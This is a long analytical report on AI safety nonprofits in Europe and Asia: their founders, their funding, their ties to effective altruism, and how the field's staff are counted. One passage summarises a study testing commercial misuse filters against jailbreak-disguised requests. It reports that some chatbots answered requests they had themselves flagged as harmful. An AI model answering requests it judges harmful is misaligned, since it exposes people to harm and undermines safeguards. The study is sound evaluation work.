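The group's most developed proposal is a treaty, which Scholefield, Martin and Barten set out in *International agreements on AI safety* (2025). Countries would agree on a computing-power threshold above which training a model requires close oversight. Auditors would then examine the model, the developer's security and its management. A network of government AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. PauseAI wants development halted until it is proven safe, whereas this treaty would stop a developer only after a bad audit.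 The threshold is a weak point because governments would have to keep lowering it as developers find ways to get the same abilities from less computing power.

KIRA, in Berlin, takes its name from the German for "center for AI risks and impacts". Its founder, Daniel Privitera, was the lead writer of the first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025. About 100 experts contributed to the report, and 30 countries nominated members to its advisory panel. The report covered bias, privacy and jobs as well as biological weapons and loss of control, so it fits both the narrow and the wide definition of AI safety. It was an international effort, but few groups of KIRA's size have had a comparable role.

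KIRA is also classified as "not determinable". Privitera's work on the report brought him into contact with researchers from EA organizations only after KIRA was founded. A dated account of what he did before KIRA would settle the matter. How one classifies KIRA's funding depends partly on how one classifies the German investor Jan Beckers, whose foundation has supported it.

### Two French groups with one parent

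SaferAI and CeSIA both grew out of EffiSciences, a French training association. Siméon Campos co-founded EffiSciences before he started SaferAI, which the 2025 tally dates to 2023. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie led EffiSciences' work on AI before he and several colleagues set up CeSIA in 2024.

Both groups are linked to effective altruism. Campos and Segerie were writing regularly on LessWrong before they founded the groups. In 2023, for example, Segerie published an essay there, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, which argued that studying the inner workings of AI models was unlikely to prevent a catastrophe. The two men are also graduates of elite schools who teach and do research in Paris, and a French official might reasonably see them that way.

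SaferAI, with 14 full-time equivalents in the tally, is best known for grading AI companies on how they manage risk. It assesses whether a company has identified the dangers of its models, set limits on the risk it will accept, and given somebody the authority to enforce them. In its July 2025 ratings, no company scored above "weak". Anthropic came first with 35%, and xAI came last of the five leading developers with 18%. The grades rest mainly on what companies publish, so a careful company that publishes little may score lower than a careless one with well-written documents. SaferAI could reply that outsiders have no reason to trust precautions they can't see.

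CeSIA is smaller, with five full-time equivalents in the tally, and divides its time between teaching, policy and research. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (2025), Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn tested commercial filters that screen what users ask a chatbot. They used harmful, borderline and harmless requests in 11 categories, some direct and others disguised with a jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards. Some of the specialized filters caught almost none of the direct harmful requests. Asking a general chatbot whether a request was harmful worked much better.

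But Claude 3.7 still answered up to 30% of the requests it had identified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. Those models are now several generations old, so the exact figures matter less than the comparison, which suggests that a company can buy a safety product that performs worse than the model it is meant to protect.

### The Brussels center

The Centre for Future Generations, formerly the International Center for Future Generations (ICFG), advises European policymakers on AI and other new technologies, including biotechnology and neurotechnology. Only part of its staff works on AI, so counting all its employees would overstate its share of the field.

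The Centre for Future Generations' best-known AI proposal is for a European public laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics organization near Geneva. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had already called for a "CERN for AI". The centre's *Building CERN for AI* combines her idea with one from Mario Draghi's report on the European economy, which recommended a funding agency like America's ARPA. Such agencies give programme managers money and wide freedom to start projects and end those that fail. The centre adapted this model for advanced AI, where it considers safety, transparency and democratic accountability essential.

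People worried about catastrophe may disagree about whether such a laboratory would help. It could do safety research that companies neglect, and Europe would depend less on American developers. It could also become another competitor in the race to build more capable systems, backed by a government reluctant to stop.

At least one ICFG employee has a clear EA tie. Jakob, a research manager, writes in his forum profile that he founded the EA community at the consulting firm McKinsey. He also used to work at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. But his employment is weak evidence about ICFG's origins, because a think tank that hires specialists in biotechnology and AI will probably recruit some effective altruists. ICFG is therefore "not determinable" until a document from the time of its launch identifies its founders and first donors.

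### Similar advice from different backgrounds

The Future Society and SaferAI both try to make the European Union's rules for advanced AI stricter and more precise. Their founders came to this work in quite different ways.

| | The Future Society | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|
| Began | 2014, Harvard Kennedy School | 2023, France |
| Founder's earlier field | Technology policy | AI safety training, LessWrong |
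| Work on European rules | Tiers of duties for general-purpose models | Technical standards for managing risk |
| Other work | Conferences, advice to governments | Ratings of AI companies |
| Staff in the 2025 tally | 18 | 14 |
| Founders | Outside | EA-linked |

Although only one of the two groups has a founder who came through EA, both want developers to assess severe risks before releasing a model and someone other than the developer to check the result. A group's policies are therefore poor evidence of its origins, and critics who infer an EA background from a concern with catastrophic risk will sometimes be wrong.

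The Future Society worked on courts, public debate and national strategies before it concentrated on the most capable models, whereas SaferAI started with severe risks. The Future Society may have moved towards EA's priorities because EA-linked donors paid for such work, but ChatGPT's release and the drafting of the AI Act might have drawn any technology policy group in Brussels to the subject.

### Jan Beckers and the Global Technology Risk Foundation

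Few European foundations fund work on catastrophic risks from AI, and most that do are new. Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute started with money from the long-established Nuffield Foundation, but German and French groups have usually had to apply to American donors or to Jaan Tallinn.

Jan Beckers, a Berlin technology investor, founded the Global Technology Risk Foundation with his sister Lisa in 2023. In September 2026 he committed €50 million to it over three to seven years, according to his press release, *Deutscher Tech-Investor Jan Beckers stellt 50 Millionen Euro bereit* (2026). That would be about €17 million a year over three years, or about €7 million a year over seven.

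The foundation's AI Safety Fund supports people rather than fixed projects and accepts applicants from any country and at any career stage. Applicants send a CV and a proposal of one to three pages, and the fund aims to reply within 21 days with a decision or an invitation to a call. According to Manifund, the foundation's grantees since 2023 include KIRA, Safe AI Germany, the AI Whistleblower Initiative and Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deception.

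Beckers made his money in business. According to Founders Pledge's *Jan Beckers*, he started six successful companies before he was 29 and invested early in the delivery company Delivery Hero. He now runs investment funds at BIT Capital, which he founded. None of this connects him with effective altruism.

His membership of Founders Pledge might link him to effective altruism (EA). The charity's members are entrepreneurs who promise to donate a share of their present or future proceeds, and its staff advise them on where to give. Open Philanthropy, EA's largest funder, gave Founders Pledge $1.5 million in December 2020 as part of its work on "growing and empowering the effective altruism community". It evidently saw the charity as a way to bring wealthy people closer to the movement.

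Founders Pledge membership is a weaker tie to EA than the Giving What We Can pledge. Members choose their own percentage and can ignore the advice, and some probably join to be around other founders. Beckers's profile is also undated, so he may have joined after setting up his foundation. Membership alone shouldn't make a donor EA-linked, because the label would then apply to many entrepreneurs whose only connection with EA is a charity adviser.

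Besides the Beckerses, the foundation lists an adviser and a chief of staff. If either has a documented EA tie and a say over grants, the foundation would count as EA-linked even if Jan Beckers did not. For now it is best treated as probably independent. If Beckers supplies most of KIRA's budget, KIRA is largely outside-funded unless his Founders Pledge membership counts as an EA tie, in which case it is EA-funded.

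Lisa Beckers, the foundation's managing director, said at the launch that AI safety needed "more independent capital". The fund's money doesn't come from Coefficient Giving, so a group it supports could survive if Coefficient Giving changed its mind about what to fund. But the fund's subjects, which include loss of control, biological weapons and the concentration of power, are close to those of the established funders, so they would do little to reassure people who share Timnit Gebru's complaint about the field's priorities.

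### Who started and runs Astralis

The Astralis Foundation is a British nonprofit with a Swedish sister foundation. It funds AI safety work in Europe and Asia, and its grantees include the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance and the European team of the Institute for Law & AI. Manifund reports that Astralis pools money from "well over a dozen donors across several countries" and that no single donor dominates. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy.

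The Astralis Foundation seems to have started with one wealthy backer. An early recruitment page, Escape the City's *Astralis Foundation*, calls it an initiative "spearheaded by a major European philanthropist" but doesn't name the person. Beckers is an obvious candidate because the Astralis homepage now quotes him, but the quotation doesn't show that he founded the organization or gives to it. If he gives to it, a nonprofit with grants from both Astralis and his own foundation would have less diversified funding than its list of funders suggests.

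Astralis Foundation's *AI Governance Fund Lead*, a later job advertisement, reports 15 "entrepreneurial donors". It also reports that the pilot stage of the foundation's main fund, Shared Horizons, raised $5.8 million from five donors and gave it to 11 organizations. The advertisement lists Jona Glade as chief executive and Vilhelm Skoglund as president.

Both men have strong EA ties. Glade spent three years at Boston Consulting Group and founded the Effective Altruism Consulting Network, which grew to more than 400 consultants. Posting as Jona on the EA Forum, he describes his next firm, cFactual, as "EA aligned". According to a cFactual recruitment notice, he also sat on the board of EA Germany, gave career advice for 80,000 Hours and commented on grant applications to one of the EA Funds. The firm's early clients included the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main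 conferences.

cFactual's notice *Strategists Strategy Fellows AI Safety EA Meta Other* mentions plans to design giving strategies for family offices, the private companies that manage rich families' money. Astralis does similar work and stresses "strong family office connections" in its job advertisement.

Skoglund came from the Scandinavian branch of effective altruism (EA). On his personal page, *Vilhelm Skoglund*, he calls himself secretary-general of Effective Altruism Sweden and EA's coordinator for the Nordic and Baltic countries. *Inspirational lecture how to make doing good better with Ville Skoglund*, an announcement by SASSE, the student association at the Stockholm School of Economics, describes him as the Swedish group's executive director. He now also runs a family office, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Vilhelm Skoglund*.

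Astralis is therefore EA-linked, whoever the first philanthropist was, because people with documented EA ties direct its money. Its donors, however, are entrepreneurs from several countries who may never have attended an EA meeting, so the money itself may come from outside EA. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding AI safety, Astralis would still have its donors, and its grantees would be better protected than groups that depend entirely on Coefficient Giving.

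It is less clear whether Astralis makes independent judgements. According to its job advertisement, the new fund manager is expected to develop the foundation's own expertise, "reducing reliance on external recommendations", which implies that outside advice shaped many of its early grants. A grantmaker who spent two and a half years on Coefficient Giving's AI governance team has since announced a move to Astralis to work on its grantmaking strategy. This will probably make the foundation more expert, but also more likely to agree with Coefficient Giving about which groups deserve support.

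The foundation has a practical reason to emphasize its European base. According to the advertisement, it works in places where "European capital commands a premium", presumably because officials in Brussels may distrust a think tank that depends on American billionaires. An official checking whether a group was independent of EA would still have to look up Glade and Skoglund.

### A European fund for present harms

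Groups that work on present harms have another source of funding in the European AI & Society Fund, which brings together foundations that want AI to serve the public and falls under the wide definition of AI safety. Since 2020 it has worked with 20 funders to give €13.6 million to public interest organizations in 27 countries, according to its *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. The Dutch Postcode Lottery has joined with €1 million for the fund's new five-year strategy.

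The fund's partners have included the Ford Foundation and Luminate, neither of which is an EA donor. Its money probably comes mostly from outside EA, though confirming this would require checking all 20 partners. The fund concentrates on public accountability and present harms, so an organization that campaigns against biased welfare algorithms would be a natural applicant. SaferAI and CeSIA would find it harder to qualify, and The Future Society would have a better chance with its work on courts than with its work on the most capable models.

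## National organizations in Japan, China and elsewhere in Asia

Scientists and volunteers have started several AI safety groups in Japan, but hardly any can pay a salary. The groups have no local funder equivalent to Jan Beckers's foundation or the European AI & Society Fund. In China, prominent academics have official backing for their AI safety work, but most of their organizations are so close to the state that they may not count as nonprofits.

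### The AI Alignment Network

The AI Alignment Network (ALIGN) promotes alignment research in Japan through study groups, talks and courses. Its chair, Koichi Takahashi, works on the use of AI in science at Keio University and at RIKEN, a large national research institute. Its co-founder Ryota Kanai is a neuroscientist who runs Araya, an AI company. *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan* (Takahashi, 2024) lists three other directors: Ippei Fujisawa, a physicist at Araya; Yusuke Hayashi, a researcher at the company Digital Design; and Hiroshi Yamakawa of the University of Tokyo, who chairs the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a nonprofit that aims to build general AI modelled on the brain.

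Takahashi was thinking about advanced AI well before ALIGN existed. In 2017 he was one of the experts who contributed to the Japanese government's draft guidelines for AI research, and in 2018 he wrote a paper on how machine intelligence might develop. Japanese academics had been meeting to discuss AI and society since about 2015, though public debate mostly concerned immediate problems such as bias, privacy and copyright.

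ALIGN's founding date is uncertain. Takahashi's slides give September 2024, but he presented them on June 30 of that year, when ALIGN already had about 100 active members and had run webinars and a contest. The year may be a mistake for 2023, since the slides also date the Future of Life Institute to 2024, ten years too late. Or Takahashi may have meant a legal registration planned for autumn 2024. Shoka Kadoi, commenting on LessWrong, described a symposium to celebrate ALIGN's establishment. This was probably the "flagship event" that Takahashi had announced for September 9, 2024, but it could have been held a year after the founding.

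ALIGN's starting date matters for judging its founders' ties to these networks. In 2024 Yamakawa published a proposal on LessWrong for research into how people could live alongside superintelligent machines. He posted it before ALIGN began only if the later date is right. One post would not establish a tie in either case, but if a founder had posted there regularly that spring, the date would determine whether to count that founder as EA-linked or as an outsider.

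Kanai's contact with the network is more substantial and came earlier. In March 2023 Araya and Conjecture, the company that Connor Leahy and Sid Black started after EleutherAI, held a two-day conference on alignment in Tokyo. EA's Long-Term Future Fund paid for the event and some travel. The conference had 65 participants, 27 of them from Japan, and included a public conversation between Kanai and Jaan Tallinn. Afterwards two EA organizers and other participants set up an online channel for discussing alignment in Japan, which soon had nearly 150 members. Araya also hired at least one researcher to work on alignment full time.

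ALIGN was probably founded outside effective altruist and rationalist networks, though a search of its directors' writings from before September 2023 could change that conclusion. Kanai already had a company and a scientific reputation, and organizing one conference with EA money is a weaker tie than holding a post in an EA organization. But the conference is a reason to doubt that ALIGN would have started when it did without foreign help. Conjecture's staff said they hoped to start a conversation about alignment in Japan.

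Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, is an outside adviser to ALIGN. Hayashi (2025), in *AIアライメントの新たな地平*, also lists David Dalrymple of ARIA, a British government research agency, as an adviser and says the community has more than 290 members. Advisers can bring in ideas and introductions, but these two men's roles are not evidence of who founded ALIGN.

The research of the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN) differs from that of the better-known safety groups, which mostly concentrate on keeping AI systems under human control. Takahashi distinguishes "micro" alignment, which concerns a single AI model, from "macro" alignment, which concerns a whole society of people and machines. One ALIGN project is about whether a society of humans, ordinary AI systems and superintelligences could reach a stable state. It uses a theory by Tadahiro Taniguchi of Kyoto University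 about how the members of a group come to share symbols and beliefs. On January 1, 2026, ALIGN opened a chapter on "intelligence symbiosis", based on a manifesto that calls for humans and AIs to protect each other's well-being.

Another project does draw on the rationalists, though indirectly. It uses singular learning theory, developed by the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe, to detect when a model in training has learned some structure in its data. Hayashi's slides cite Watanabe's 2009 book and several LessWrong posts that explain the theory. Citing LessWrong doesn't make Hayashi a rationalist, but it shows how hard it has become to work on alignment anywhere without using the community's writings.

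### A hundred people and two and a half salaries

Esa Koskinen, a volunteer director of AI Safety Tokyo, spent about 120 hours in 2026 researching the finances of Japanese AI safety groups. He acknowledges that he is an interested party because he runs one of the groups and is looking for donors, which gives him a reason to make the groups seem busy and poor. But he checked his estimates with people in other parts of the community and published the spreadsheet behind them.

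| Group | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Shiba AI Lab | About 35 researchers | Almost none |
| Independent researchers | About 25 | Almost none |
| AI Safety Tokyo | 6 board members | Almost none |
| ALIGN | 6 board members | Almost none |
| AGI Hub | 4 board members | $1,250 a month for one employee |
| TARA Tokyo | 3 part-time teaching assistants | Half of one full-time post |
| Other groups | About 25 part-time volunteers | Almost none |

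These figures add up to 104 people, perhaps with some double counting, but only about 2.5 full-time equivalents of paid work. Japan has one of the larger AI safety communities outside the United States and Britain by headcount, but all its groups together have half as much paid staff time as CeSIA, the French center.

The volunteers still get a lot done. Researchers from Shiba AI Lab have presented work at ICML and ICLR, two of the main machine-learning conferences. AGI Hub explains the risk of human extinction to the general public, and TARA Tokyo teaches ARENA, a training course in technical AI safety. Koskinen counts about 80 events in the past year. AI Safety Tokyo hosted an annual technical conference in 2024 and 2025, but in 2026 the conference moved to Oxford, where the company Noeon Research ran it with a university institute. Koskinen blames the move on the lack of funding in Tokyo.

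He estimates that the groups could use another $2.1 million in 2027, which would raise paid employment from 2.5 to 44 full-time equivalents, at about $51,000 per additional post. Yet he puts the full cost of employing a mid-career researcher in Japan at $60,000 a year, and at that rate the 41.5 additional posts would cost about $2.5 million. The lower figure makes sense if some posts are junior or start partway through the year. Even at $60,000, a researcher in Japan would cost roughly half as much as an entry-level one in the United States, where Koskinen estimates the cost at $105,000 to $140,000.

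The one-fifth threshold for EA funding means little with budgets this small, because a single grant to rent a hall could move a group across it. Foreign grants have been rare, partly because applications take so long to prepare, so Koskinen and others are setting up a nonprofit to apply for the whole community and pass the money on. If Coefficient Giving or a similar donor supplied the $2.1 million, nearly every AI safety group in Japan would become EA-funded within a year, regardless of who founded it.

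The founders of the other groups are harder to check than ALIGN's. AI Safety Tokyo says it was founded in January 2023 and works alongside Effective Altruism Japan. It also partners with ALIGN. These partnerships don't establish who founded it, so AI Safety Tokyo is "not determinable" until a record from its first months shows who started it and what they had done before.

### Japan's government institute

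The Japanese government opened its own AI safety institute in February 2024, inside an agency that the economy ministry and the Digital Agency oversee. In April 2026 the institute had 31 staff, some of whom also held other jobs, and the prime minister wanted it to grow to about 200. The government gave it ¥380 million (about $2.4 million) in the 2024 supplementary budget and ¥8.8 billion (about $56 million) in the 2025 one, according to Koskinen. The volunteers want $2.1 million, which is less than 4% of the 2025 amount.

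None of this money reaches these nonprofits, because the institute runs no grant programme and Japan's public funding for outside safety research goes through schemes built for companies and consortia. The institute has mostly published guides to evaluating and attacking AI systems, a data-quality handbook and an open-source testing tool. It has signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic but has published no evaluation of a frontier model.

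Koskinen attributes this partly to the institute's leaders, many of whom are still executives at large technology companies, and partly to a ministry whose main aim is to attract investment in AI. He is not a disinterested source, since he has tried without success to interest the institute in funding local groups. He credits the institute with making Japan a neutral party in international talks on AI safety. The institute is a government office, not a nonprofit, so it is not one of the groups covered here, but it accounts for nearly all the money in AI safety in Japan.

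### Who built China's AI safety association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched publicly in February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its organizers call it China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) dates the founding to June 2025, which must be wrong, because the association's website was already online when DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) appeared on February 6, a few days before the launch.

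CnAISDA is a coalition of eight institutions: Tsinghua University, Peking University, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, two research bodies under the industry ministry, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Its postal address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

The fullest account of the origins of the China AI Safety and Development Association is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews and a large body of Chinese documents. It gives most of the credit to four people. Andrew Yao is the only Turing Award winner in China. Xue Lan, a technology policy specialist at Tsinghua, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Zeng Yi is a professor at the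 Chinese Academy of Sciences who works on AI ethics and brain-inspired AI.

A few Chinese scientists were already worried about catastrophic risks in the late 2010s. In 2021 an advisory body chaired by Xue Lan published ethical norms for AI, including keeping it under human control. The decisive change came in November 2023, when Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit and Chinese experts began to want one too. Several of them said so on a panel in Beijing in June 2024, in reply to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. A month later the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety.

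Elmgren and Guest's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* describes how new bodies in Beijing and Shanghai competed for national status over the next few months. Websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute, and outsiders did not know which to believe. A coalition made it unnecessary for the government to choose between the competitors.

The founders and the government seem to have wanted different things from it. Yao appears to sincerely fear advanced AI. He told a conference in Shanghai in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Singer and colleagues think the government mainly wanted to be included in international discussions. China had not been among the ten founding members of the network that the world's AI safety institutes formed in San Francisco in November 2024.

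Several months after its launch, CnAISDA had no staff or budget of its own, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, by the same three researchers. Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and has more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's website was only in English, which suggests that it was meant for readers abroad. CnAISDA doesn't test AI models, though some of its members do. It has organized events, including the first plenary session on AI safety at Shanghai's World AI Conference, according to *Special Edition*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that follows AI safety.

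People and organizations from the better-known safety network appear at several points in this history. Besides Tegmark's remarks, the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the risk of extinction in May 2023, which Zeng and other leading Chinese academics signed. Yao, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio convene a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Singer and colleagues conclude that ideas about AI safety spread to China from abroad and changed to suit local politics. One of the three, Oliver Guest, works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which is inside the effective altruist network, so he would have been well placed to notice a stronger connection.

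Influencing an organization in this way is different from founding it. Yao, Xue and Fu were powerful figures in Chinese science and government long before they discussed AI risk with foreigners, and signing a joint statement doesn't give them a role in effective altruism or commit them to it. On the evidence so far, CnAISDA's founders are outsiders to the movement. Whether CnAISDA is a nonprofit is a separate question.

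### Zeng Yi's two institutes

Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* lists Zeng Yi as founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, founding director of the Center for Long-term AI, and director of both a research center on AI ethics and a laboratory for "safe AI and superalignment".

The Beijing institute, Beijing-AISI, is the easier of the two to trace. Several bureaus of the Beijing city government set it up on September 3, 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. Zeng's deputy, Wei Kai, came from a research academy backed by the industry ministry. The city's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology supervises the institute, according to Beijing Normal University, one of its partners. The institute studies long-term AI risks and practical safety problems, and appears to evaluate Chinese models. It also works with several companies, including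 the AI security firm RealAI.

The institute was not on CnAISDA's first list of members, although Zeng was one of the association's ten named experts. He had earlier announced his own Chinese AI safety network, and in September 2024 he showed a slide at the United Nations about a body with almost the same name as the association later launched in Paris. These events are consistent with a contest in which Zeng won a place for himself but not for his institute, though nobody involved has confirmed this.

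Much less is known about the Center for Long-term AI. Its name does not establish a tie to longtermism, because an interest in the long term is too common. An October 2024 paper about protecting language models from jailbreaks listed the center with the Beijing institute and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng had senior posts at all three, so the center may share people with the other two and have few of its own. Its classification is "not determinable" until it can be settled by a registration record giving its date, legal form and first funder.

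### Whether state bodies count as nonprofits

CnAISDA and the Beijing institute do not exist to make money, which is enough to make them nonprofits under some definitions. The term normally also implies that an organization is separate from the government, a condition that takes some care to apply in China.

An organization supervised by an official body can still be included. Chinese nonprofits have traditionally needed a government department to sponsor them before they could register, so excluding every supervised group would exclude most of Chinese civil society. The Beijing institute's description of itself as a "new type of research and development institution" doesn't show whether it is a nonprofit, because Chinese rules let such institutions register as nonprofits, public institutions or companies.

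A more useful test is who created the body and who can replace its head. City bureaus created the Beijing institute and can very likely change its leadership too. The case for counting CnAISDA is even weaker. DigiChina found no clear sign that it was a government office, but all its members are under state supervision. Fu has said that it had government support, and an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, later confirmed that support. CnAISDA also lacks the staff and budget of a separate organization, so counting it would mean counting Tsinghua and its partners again under another name.

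LawZero was already a private nonprofit with private donors before any government joined, which makes its case different from China's even though the Canadian and German governments may soon supply most of its money. It is still fair to object that this distinction treats China more strictly than Canada, but the closer comparison for China is with the government institutes in Tokyo and London, which are not called nonprofits.

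Leaving the Chinese bodies out also avoids a misleading count. Effective altruists rarely found government agencies, which taxpayers fund, so almost every official AI safety institute would be coded "outside-founded and outside-funded". Including ten or fifteen of them would make the field look much more independent of EA than its nonprofits are. CnAISDA and the Beijing institute are good evidence that concern about advanced AI has official supporters outside the West, but they are not exceptions to the usual account of who founded the field's nonprofits.

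### Concordia AI

Concordia AI, in Beijing, looks much more like a Western AI safety nonprofit than either of them does. It publishes research and newsletters about AI safety in China, advises on policy and brings Chinese and foreign experts together. In July 2025, Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models, with an assessment of various Chinese and foreign models. One of Concordia's managers, Kwan Yee Ng, helped write the International AI Safety Report.

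Its founder, Brian Tse, was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI safety, according to SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025). He also advised the Partnership on AI, which companies and nonprofits run jointly. That record alone might suggest that he came from outside effective altruist and rationalist networks.

But Tse was also a policy affiliate of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's introduction to his talk on cooperation between China and the West. The talk is undated there, but he said that OpenAI had withheld its GPT-2 model "earlier this year", which places it in 2019. He argued that rivals racing to build AI might neglect safety, and suggested calling this danger "the Bostrom Trap". He also said that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the principles from the Future of Life Institute's 2017 Asilomar conference had influenced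 Chinese thinkers.

A talk on the Forum would not be enough by itself to place Tse in these networks, and an affiliation can be a light commitment. That also made Stuart Russell a borderline case, but Russell had decades of his own work on AI, while Tse was building a new career in the field and Bostrom's institute was one of his main affiliations. GovAI's *Brian Tse* also lists him as an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began within that institute. Concordia's Ng had worked there too, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*, but this matters only if she was a founder.

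The introduction to the 2019 talk mentions Tse's Oxford affiliation but no company, so he probably founded Concordia later, when he already had a tie to EA. Concordia is therefore best classified as EA-linked, unless a record shows that it was founded before his Oxford affiliation.

Concordia may not be a nonprofit. SCAI describes it as a social enterprise, and GovAI's page uses an earlier name, Concordia Consulting. Social enterprises pursue a public purpose but can earn their income by selling services, and some are legally companies. If clients pay for most of Concordia's work, it may depend less on EA donors than its founder's history suggests. Confirming this would require accounts that show the split between fees and grants.

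China therefore has few clear examples of AI safety nonprofits founded outside the EA and rationalist networks. Organizations with founders from outside those networks belong largely to the state, and the founder of the best-known independent one has ties to Oxford's part of the EA network. Officials are wary of groups they don't control, and a young founder who wants to work on AI risk outside the state has few local patrons, so they may turn to foreign institutes for training and contacts.

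### India, South Korea and Singapore

The governments of India, South Korea and Singapore have set up AI safety institutes, which are public bodies like Japan's. South Korea and Singapore were among the ten founding members of the international network. India announced its institute in January 2025 as a network of existing organizations, and Singer and colleagues point out that the announcement didn't discuss whether advanced AI might become hard to control.

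Under the wide definition of AI safety, local founders are easy to find. The Centre for Internet and Society in Bengaluru began in 2008 as a research group on digital rights and access to knowledge. Its first executive director, Sunil Abraham, came from the free-software movement, and its founding donor was the Kusuma Trust, the charity of an Indian entrepreneur who made his fortune in online gambling. The centre has since studied how Indian hospitals, banks and government departments use AI. It was founded outside effective altruist and rationalist networks, and its founding date is strong evidence of this because the centre is older than both LessWrong and the name "effective altruism".

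Jinbonet, the Korean Progressive Network, is older still and predates even MIRI. Activists in Seoul started it in 1998 to provide internet services to trade unions and civic groups. Its campaigns against surveillance led it to AI. In 2021 it joined other groups in protesting against the justice ministry for giving companies travellers' airport photographs to train facial recognition software. It too was founded outside EA networks, and its work is clearly distinct from EA projects. Recent accounts would show how far either group relies on EA-linked money today, though neither works on the kinds of risk that such donors usually fund.

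India also has an academic centre similar to the Stanford Center for AI Safety. The Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras opened in 2023 under the computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran, with help from a $1 million Google grant. Ravindran had spent his career on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and came to the subject through his own research. The centre is part of a public university, so a strict count of nonprofits would exclude it, as it would Stanford's.

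Singapore's AI Verify Foundation is hard to classify for the same reason as the Beijing institute, though the two countries have very different governments. It develops open-source tools for testing AI systems, including one for large language models, and companies such as Google, IBM and Microsoft joined at its launch in 2023. It is legally a not-for-profit, but Singapore's media and technology regulator wholly owns it. Judged by who created it and who can replace its head, it belongs with the government institutes. Counting it as a nonprofit because of its legal form would mean counting the Beijing institute too, if that is also registered as one.

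## How many there are

A count of the whole field depends on dozens of small decisions, such as whether AI Verify counts as a nonprofit. On the best public list, about 16% of the staff at AI safety nonprofits work for organizations founded, or probably founded, by people outside effective altruist and rationalist networks. The figure is about 12% without the two AI ethics institutes on the list. Both figures are provisional, because more than half of the staff work at organizations whose founders' backgrounds have not been checked.

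### The list

The best public tally of AI safety staff is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. McAleese estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalent staff, with 600 doing technical research and 500 doing other work such as policy and campaigning. He estimated about 400 for 2022.

He searched for organizations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds, and then visited their websites. He estimated the size of each from its team page, LinkedIn and its published research, and called the final figure an "intuitive guess". Ryan Kidd of the training programme MATS also gave him data.

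McAleese's totals don't quite match his tables. An early version listed Apart Research twice, with 10 and 40 FTE. He later replaced the two entries with a single one of 30, but the technical table still gives the old totals of 70 organizations and 645 FTE, while its rows add up to 69 and 629. The non-technical table lists 45 organizations with 489 FTE, but his text gives 49 with 500. The count below uses the rows.

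A newer list exists, but it isn't public. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* is by a contractor who estimated the headcount and spending of every organization found in spring 2026. MATS, which owns the data, was expected to publish a report later that year, but none had appeared by early December.

### How far to trust the headcounts

Some of McAleese's figures are close to later counts. He listed 31 full-time-equivalent staff at METR, an evaluation nonprofit. It had 35 staff in August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report of a Business Insider article. Ordinary growth over a year could explain the difference.

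Others look too low or too high. A member of Berkeley's CHAI told him it had about 18 technical FTE, not 10. Someone at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of very advanced AI, which would reduce its 25 FTE to about six. The list gives China's CnAISDA 10 FTE, although CnAISDA has no staff of its own.

EleutherAI has 5 FTE on the list but reports 15 full- and part-time staff. Five may be a fair guess at how many of them work on safety, since part of EleutherAI's work is building open datasets and studying how models learn.

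Anyone attempting a count has to decide how much of each organization to include. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* gives the example of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which handles research expenses for 26 groups, some of them working on dangers other than AI. A count based on team pages could also easily include the same person several times. The contractor found one man in senior positions at four organizations and learned that he had funded many safety groups and often became a leader or adviser in them. Kidd is chief executive of MATS, sits on two other boards and advises five more organizations.

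Omissions are probably a bigger problem than wrong headcounts. The list leaves out Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington policy group with 34 employees, founded by a former congressman. It also leaves out DAIR, KIRA, AI Safety Asia and all the Japanese groups. One reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years had risen since his 2022 version, because McAleese had found more people who were already working on safety in those years. The reader calculated that if this pattern continues, the current figures could be 50% to 100% too low.

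The omissions are unlikely to be random. McAleese published the list on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, got data from someone inside the network, and relied on readers for corrections. Such a list is much more likely to include a group that people in the network know than one that works in Japanese or came out of a trade union. It therefore probably understates the outsiders' share, though it is hard to say by how much.

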